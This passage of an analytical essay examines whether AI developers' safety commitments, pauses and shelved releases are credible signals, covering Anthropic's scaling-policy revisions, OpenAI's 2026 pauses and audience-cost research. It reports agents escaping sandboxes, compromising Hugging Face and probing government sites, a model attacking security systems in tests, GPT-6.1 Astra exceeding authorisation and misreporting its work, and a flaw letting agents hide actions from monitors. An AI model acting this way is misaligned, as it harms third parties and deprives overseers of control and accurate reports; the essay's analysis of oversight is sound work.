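Anthropic also said that its tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results too, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards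 it expected to need at higher levels. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but chose not to because this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

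The argument about competition is sound, but its strength depends on how close the rivals are and whether they would react to the pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Pausing would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage for the reasons it gives, which is also why people would have believed the signal.

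Anthropic also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had not used its escape clause, but it rewrote the promise because it expected to need a release later. The wording of an escape clause gives outsiders little protection if the company can amend the document, because the company can change any conditions for release that it cannot meet.

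In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls public but not binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October it also planned a further policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. A goal with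 a date and a measure is easier to check than a binding promise about an undefined ASL-4. But Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and graded the result, and missing the deadline would not have required it to stop anything.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Burdensome consequences can also discourage a company from admitting that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that this was Anthropic's other main justification for version 3.0.

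Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it declares this, it has to delay the model at a cost of $4 billion. If it keeps quiet and the model has crossed the threshold, there is a 20% chance that outsiders later show it, which would cost the company $12 billion. Keeping quiet then costs 0.6 × 0.2 × 12 = $1.44 billion on average. Suppose the company also cares about the public and counts the danger as a $2 billion loss if the model has crossed. That adds 0.6 × 2 = $1.2 billion, for a total of $2.64 billion. This is still well below $4 billion, so even this fairly conscientious company has a reason to keep quiet.

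But if the required safeguards cost only $1 billion, even a company with no concern for the public would declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. It was unsure whether its models had passed the ASL-3 threshold, but adopted the safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls reasonable cost. It changed the policy before it reached levels where the same caution might have meant a halt. One company's behaviour can't confirm the theory, and conscientiousness would also explain the precaution.

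This incentive can affect the decision even when the people making it are honest. Someone has to interpret an ambiguous test result, and colleagues whose product depends on the answer will easily see reasons to delay stopping.

Anthropic's solution was to let itself report that a model is dangerous without automatically having to stop. This gives it less reason to hide the danger, but it also makes the report less useful to anyone who wants the company to slow down. Williams and Freund expect that reporting unacceptably high risk and then justifying the model's release anyway would cause much less reaction than breaking a commitment to pause. A company could keep the requirement to stop and still remove much of the temptation to hide danger by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

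### Did Anthropic break its word?

Much of the argument over version 3.0 concerns what Anthropic had originally promised. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he says that Anthropic is responsible for that. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast of his ship so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he asked to be untied. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its commitments by revising the policy.

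Critics say Anthropic employees encouraged this impression. One critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, often when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. They presented the scaling policy as the explicit commitment by which he should judge them. He concludes that a company has not committed itself to pause under a certain condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, because the decision then depends on whether its leaders still think pausing is a good idea. Other critics say that people chose jobs partly because of the promise. Defenders of the revision accept that these accounts may be partly true but say they have seen few specifics about who promised what.

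Private conversations are hard to verify, but Karnofsky's concession supports part of the critics' case. So do Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the change than the critics are but write that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still thinks that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes later agreements harder, among AI companies and between companies and governments.

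Anthropic can reasonably defend its reversal on the wording of the promise, since it had published both the escape clause and its right to revise. That defence is weaker if recruits and the public believed that Anthropic had bound itself, because the company then received the benefits of a binding commitment while keeping the freedom of a conditional one.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they consider the best choice. They value the new reports, especially because these also cover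 some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they think the change makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that others will use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

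Their verdict rests partly on their stated belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If that is right, the company gave up very little restraint and its statements became more accurate. Someone who put the chance of a real pause at, say, one in three would consider the exchange much worse.

### What remains of the promise to pause

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it clarified that it might pause even when none of its specific commitments required it, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to show that Anthropic had broken this last commitment, because they can't tell whether a company has strongly considered something.

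Two firmer promises to delay remain, both in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Under the first promise, Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

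Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, a situation Anthropic itself considers likely. In the earlier example, all four rivals would be careful enough in only 24% of cases. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay anything while it does.

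Anthropic's policy also now handles uncertainty about rivals differently. Version 2 bound Anthropic unless it could point to a careless rival, so uncertainty left the commitment in force. Now Anthropic is free to continue unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and in those cases the commitment will mostly not take effect.

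Anthropic has also changed the threshold on which these promises depend. In version 3.0, a model would cross it by being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic had decided not to count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall rate stayed constant. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and it reasons that in this case the existing trend might just continue. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The older policy would have required a safety case much sooner, when a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

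A trigger this late may also apply when the company has the most to lose by stopping. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. If he is right, the promise to delay takes effect just as the company achieves what its investors have paid for.

### Release clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

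Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made a commitment that depends on what other developers do. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise is unusual because it obliges OpenAI to stop when a rival is close to succeeding, whereas most clauses of this kind let a company continue. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's values are good enough, and most companies would struggle to judge a competitor favourably when it is about to beat them.

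OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, contains a more conventional release clause. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Its chief executive has since expressed concerns similar to Anthropic's about the difficulty of slowing down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

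| Framework | What lets the company do less | What happens when the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | The commitment holds |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The commitment holds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No clear lead, and at least one rival without strong safeguards | The promise to delay does not apply |
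| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | The commitment holds |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar measures | Not specified |

OpenAI's clause is the best designed of these because using it would be visible and would still leave a minimum standard. If a company must announce that it is lowering its safeguards and name the rival that justifies this, the rival can dispute the claim. A company following Google DeepMind's wording could relax its measures without telling anyone. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer also prevents two companies from taking turns citing each other to lower their safeguards until neither has any left. These protections would not help much, though, if OpenAI amended the framework instead of using the clause.

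### Who can change the promise, and who judges it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The trust cannot veto amendments, and Mowshowitz understands the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule it in any case. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice to the public.

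A notice period would make a company's promise to stop harder to escape. If the company had to announce any loosening of its rules six months ahead, and a model failed a safety test in September, it couldn't loosen them in response until March. By then its safeguards might be ready, or a rival's launch might matter less. Employees and customers would also have time to object while the old rule still applied. The company could still be allowed to tighten its rules immediately.

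It can be hard to tell whether a change loosens a policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, it covered models that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The newer threshold seems to require a more capable model, so fewer models would meet it, but it also requires less damage, so more would. If a company had to wait six months only for changes that loosened its policy, it would have a strong incentive to dispute which changes count. A long notice period would also delay the correction of mistakes, and Anthropic has found several in its own policy. Some laws now require companies to publish frameworks, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,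 notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document for California's law, so a rule about amending one document may not apply to the other.

A company must also choose who decides whether it has kept its word. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company should do next. If the argument for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is a real check on the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model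 and Anthropic or the trust considers the public version significantly redacted. Since April 2026, the trust can also ask for a review at other times.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether to extend the delay it announced in November 2026. Amodei described the decision to delay as proactive and not a response to any incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, but it has not said publicly what result would satisfy it.

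## Pauses, delays and shelved releases as signals

Stopping a training run or keeping a model off the market should be stronger evidence of a developer's restraint than a promise. How much stronger depends on whether the people the developer wants to persuade can see the cost, whether a racing developer would have been unwilling to accept it, and whether caution explains the decision better than any other motive.

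A pause after an accident is weak evidence that a developer is cautious, because a racing developer would probably pause too. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be cautious or racing, and its AI agents have just broken into another company's systems. If 90% of cautious developers and 80% of racing ones would pause training to repair their defences, a pause raises the chance that this developer is cautious only from 50% to 53%. If there had been no accident, and 30% of cautious developers but only 5% of racing ones would have paused anyway, the same pause would raise the chance to 86%.

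### Claude, ChatGPT and the quarrel on OpenAI's board

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET brief published in October 2023, was an early attempt to interpret a delay as a signal. Helen Toner, one of its co-authors, worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board, and the brief became part of a fight for control of the company.

Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting". Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Toner and her co-authors counted the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost, and concluded that the wait had made its safety commitments more credible. They were less impressed by OpenAI's own signal, the system card it published with GPT-4 to describe the model's risks.

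"Installment cost" is an awkward label for the delay, because Anthropic had not promised to wait and could have ended the cost at any time by releasing Claude. But the delay does well on the second test, because a racing developer would be unlikely to have held back a working chatbot that could have brought it attention and investment. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei later calling the decision "very commercially expensive". He said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

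What Anthropic gave up by holding Claude back in 2022 was much harder to see. Few people outside the industry knew that Claude existed, and ChatGPT had not yet shown how valuable an early launch could be. Anthropic didn't know this either, so it probably gave up more than it expected to. Some people in the field suspect that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude and hurried as a result. Nobody has established this, but if it is true, OpenAI learned how capable Anthropic was and wasn't reassured by its restraint.

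Altman objected to the comparison. He said in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism. Toner told the board that she had written for an academic audience and wished she had phrased things better. According to a New Yorker account summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then played board members off against one another to force her out. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that he had at one point supported removing her. In November he and Toner were among the directors who dismissed Altman. Altman returned less than five days later, after staff threatened to leave.

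Toner testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's case against OpenAI that there was "no one single cause" for the board's firing of Altman, and Fortune (2026) quotes her as citing concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the firing to a paper about signalling, but the quarrel over the paper does show that Altman cared how a regulator might read the comparison.

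Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). The launch was therefore evidence about OpenAI's managers but revealed very little about the directors who were supposed to control them. The company may not have had a single intention for outsiders to infer.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.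 This pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs continued in the meantime, and Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products did too. OpenAI did not list pretraining among the activities it had stopped.

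OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, so no outsider could have checked it while it lasted. A developer racing its competitors might well have paused too, because agents that can break into another company can also damage their own developer's systems and expose it to lawsuits. OpenAI therefore had selfish reasons to repair its sandboxes before doing anything else.

The longer hold is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended, before it went ahead with the largest run, which goes beyond fixing a sandbox. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Still, even a racing developer might hesitate to start its biggest run in an environment like the one its agents had just escaped.

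OpenAI had another reason to slow down, unrelated to Hugging Face. On 7 August it said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House. Under this if-then commitment, OpenAI declared that its own model might be dangerous and accepted a delay, as supporters of such commitments hope companies will.

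But the delay was short, and OpenAI decided when to end it. By 1 September, 25 days later, the company had confirmed that Astra met the threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Because OpenAI had never given a launch date, outsiders could not tell how late the model was.

The work OpenAI did during a delay is easier to examine than the delay itself. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but outside evaluators can run similar ones on a released model, whereas they can't observe a pause after it has ended.

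### The September pause

The second stoppage began with a smaller accident. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that when its monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such a breach, staff took much longer than that standard allowed.

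OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. This went further than the restrictions in force at the time of its August announcement, which held back many workloads but allowed some Astra training and evaluations that met its new security requirements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI decided on the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, agents had found developer keys to government data. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Officials said the agents had obtained nothing secret, but a company in that position has legal and political reasons to stop, whatever it believes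 about AI's long-term danger.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that depended entirely on its own confidence. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, five days before the public heard of it. OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that wanted to slow down only while OpenAI did could not have used these announcements to do so.

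The pause left some evidence that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Updated versions of Brotli and a public record of the flaw have since been released, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Outsiders can confirm from this that OpenAI did serious security work, but not that it stopped training during that work.

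On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

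A cancelled launch is easier for outsiders to see than a paused training run. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September escape.

In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave them inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less "lazy", meaning that it persisted with difficult tasks, but that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised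 actions.

The timing was probably inconvenient for OpenAI, because the announcement came the day before its developer conference, where it had often presented new products. The announcement also drew attention to a fault that outsiders might never have discovered. Both facts count in OpenAI's favour. But customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, and OpenAI would have had to deal with their complaints. A developer intent on racing might therefore also have shelved the model, simply because it was a poor product.

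The test results would help outsiders distinguish these explanations. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed narrowly and most customers would have preferred it to the existing model, OpenAI gave up sales for the sake of safety, but it gave up very little if the new model would have driven customers away.

### When restraint is good for business

Altman also postponed OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. In an interview released on 12 September, the day he endorsed pacing, he said the company would not go public in 2026. TheWrap reported that he told Fortune it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" with everything happening in safety. According to Berkowitz, Altman explained that OpenAI had a lot of safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

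Postponing a listing easily passes the first test, because everyone can see whether a company has listed its shares. The second test is harder to pass, because postponing a listing doesn't slow any model, and a racing developer might prefer to stay private if it can raise money elsewhere. The weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked another company were also a bad time to ask investors for a high price. Altman's reasoning may be sincere, since shareholders who want growth could make a later pause harder. But by staying private, OpenAI also avoids publishing a prospectus, the kind of document that gave outsiders their best evidence of Anthropic's delay.

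Anthropic was planning its own listing at the time, with a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to TheWrap. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told the outlet that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". If a reputation for caution raised that valuation by only 1%, shareholders would gain $20 billion, and a racing developer would gladly accept a short delay for that. Analysts at Fudan University similarly see Anthropic's longer record as an effort to build a story about safety that strengthens its market position.

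The same doubt applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release on 7 April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card and gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. The public could see that the model was withheld, and Anthropic gave up a broad launch of its most capable model. But calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is, and the selected partners could use it in the meantime. Either caution or marketing could explain the decision, so outsiders can't learn much from it about which mattered more.

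Anthropic's suspension of two of its models in June was not a signal, because it followed a government order. On 12 June the US government issued a directive that barred people who were not US nationals from using Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone a day later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts how the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the directive soon afterwards. Anthropic presumably lost revenue during those weeks, perhaps more than in some voluntary delays. But a developer racing its competitors would have faced the same order, so obeying it revealed nothing about Anthropic's intentions.

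Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, announced in November, is in one respect more credible as a signal than OpenAI's pauses, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic could still have had commercial reasons for the delay.

| Decision | Could outsiders see the cost? | Would a racing developer have refused to pay it? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Mostly afterwards | Probably | The product needed more work |
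| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, but not its size | Unclear | Publicity |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer 2026 | No | Probably not | Repairs after an accident |
| OpenAI holds its largest run until 28 August | Only from OpenAI's statements | Possibly | Fear of another accident |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August | No, because it had set no public date | Possibly | Fear of liability for cyberattacks |
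| OpenAI postpones its share listing, September | Yes | Probably not | A bad time to sell shares |
| OpenAI stops work on its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Partly, from 25 September | Probably not | Repairs and legal exposure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Yes, but not its size | Unclear | A poor product |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | Partly, through its prospectus | Probably not | Reputation with investors |

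### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time, the new defences and anything OpenAI lost by training its models later.

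OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so monitoring $100 million worth of computing would cost about $20 million more. This installment cost grows with the company's work and continues long after the pause. It is better evidence of a lasting change than a two-week stoppage, if someone can confirm that OpenAI keeps paying it. But monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own agents, so a racing developer might pay for some of it too.

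The cost of the idle time is harder to estimate. OpenAI had to pay for its chips and staff whether or not a run went ahead, but it could use many of them for smaller experiments or security work. The pause therefore cost more than the repair bill but less than the whole cost of a data centre.

How much a company loses by delaying or shelving a product depends on what its customers do instead. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month more than the one it replaces. A six-week delay costs about $150 million if customers wait. If some of them switch to a rival and the company loses $20 million a month for two years as a result, the delay costs another $480 million. An outsider might estimate the $150 million from the company's prices and past sales, but the $480 million depends on how good the rival's product is and whether the rival also slows down.

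The most important loss from a delay is the developer's research lead, which is also the hardest to measure. If OpenAI's largest run started a few weeks late, the company may have lost a great deal if a competitor used those weeks to reach a new capability first, or very little if the delay taught it how to train later models more safely. OpenAI probably can't say which happened, and it has an incentive to describe the loss as large when it wants credit for restraint.

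In August, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, saw no reason to join its pause. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which also noted that neither company was stopping altogether. Any pause that follows an accident has this weakness, because a competitor can blame the accident on the other company's poor security and see no reason to slow down. In September David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call for a slowdown was an election-season manipulation or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models within two weeks, but its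 agent had just escaped, so the pause could not show whether OpenAI would have accepted his challenge without an accident.

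## Who punishes a broken promise

When Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves, he was threatening them with an audience cost, but he didn't say who would impose it. A broken promise hurts a company only if somebody notices and then withholds something the company wants. Political scientists have spent two decades measuring whether voters punish presidents this way. There is less evidence on companies, but some comes from the promises AI developers have broken or weakened since 2023.

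### Presidents who go back on their word

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, from experiments embedded in opinion surveys. Participants read that one country had invaded another. In some versions the US president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The empty threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points, although the United States stayed out either way. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

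A promise to slow down is a promise not to act, so Tomz's study of threats to act is an imperfect guide to it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) compares the two kinds of commitment. In 2014 the researchers recruited 2,226 people online and gave them a story similar to Tomz's. Half read that the president had threatened to send forces, and half that he had said the United States would stay out. He then either kept his word or broke it. Some of those who read that he broke it also read that he had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change.

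| What the president did | Approval if he kept his word and the outcome was the same | Approval if he broke it | Approval if he broke it after new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to send forces, then stayed out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Said he would stay out, then sent forces | 53% | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out, compared with 22 for the empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that participants may have understood "stay out" as "stay out for now". The threat also had a stated trigger, which made it easier to see that the president had failed to act. If that explains the difference, a company should suffer more for breaking an if-then commitment with a clear threshold than for breaking a promise to pace itself.

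Even the 12-point penalty is uncertain. Quek found a similar penalty for breaking a commitment to peace, but researchers who later repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment found no penalty for breaking the promise to stay out.

New information removed most of the penalty. The president who sent forces after promising not to was only 2 points behind the one who had threatened from the start to send them, a difference that could easily be chance. The president who dropped his threat after new information did better than one who had never made it. An earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, which introduced the new-information condition, had found a smaller, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction, 39% approval against 33%. *Is there a Trump effect?*, a later experiment on whether Donald Trump would be punished for inconsistency, found that an appeal to the national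 interest also reduced the penalty, and that his own party's supporters punished him as much as his opponents did.

This weakens audience costs as a way to slow AI development, because a developer always has new information, such as a rival's release or a test that proved less informative than hoped. If a good excuse shrank a company's penalty in the same proportion as the president's, from 12 to 2, a $12 billion loss would become $2 billion, which would no longer deter even the cautious developer in the earlier worked example. The excuse in the survey was unusually strong, though, because participants were told as a fact that the information existed. A company has to persuade people of that, and many will suspect that it found the reason after making the decision.

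### What people say and what they do

Historical evidence supports the theory less than the surveys do. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would clearly commit them, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played a part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

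Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down from a threat will either not make it or carry it out, so the largest audience costs never appear in the record. The same bias affects the record of AI companies. A developer that expected a broken promise to ruin it would have made a weaker promise, so the breaches that outsiders can study are probably the ones that companies expected to survive.

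Snyder and Borghard also describe how leaders get out of commitments. Leaders word a threat vaguely, then later say that the event was not the kind they had in mind or that some milder action has already fulfilled the threat. A promise to slow progress below what it "otherwise could be" is vague enough to make this easy.

People may also keep dealing with someone they no longer trust. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a large future military build-up by either China or Japan. Half also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. That information cut the share who thought China likely to honour future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points, which was not statistically significant. But the broken commitment had no clear effect on whether people wanted their government to work with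 either country. Customers might likewise believe less of what a developer says but keep buying its product. Those who already like the company may also lose less trust in it when it breaks a promise, as happened with Japan.

An audience cost also has to be visible to the party the promise is meant to reassure. If OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to punish Anthropic for speeding up, Anthropic's promise will not persuade OpenAI to slow down, however angry the public would be. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to judge a foreign leader who had threatened a US military base and then backed down. Respondents thought the leader's approval at home would be about 29 points lower than if he had made no threat. They expected nearly the same loss for a dictator (30 points) as for an elected leader (27 points).

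That last result should worry anyone who hopes to reassure rivals this way. A dictator can lose 30 points of approval and stay in office. The survey asked about approval, so participants didn't have to consider whether the angry public had any power over its leader. With a company, whether the public has that power matters more than how angry it is.

### A company's audiences

The experiments leave out much of what makes a company hard to punish. Every participant learns about the breach and can disapprove without losing anything. The participants are also all citizens, whose votes a president needs at the next election. A company depends on groups that want different things from it, and some of them benefit when it breaks a promise to slow down.

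Employees have the most immediate power, because a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. They are also the most likely to notice a breach, since some of them run the tests and start the training runs. But many own shares that gain value if the company moves faster, and a researcher who cares about safety may think she can do more good by staying. OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in 2023 when they helped bring Altman back, though they used it to overrule the board.

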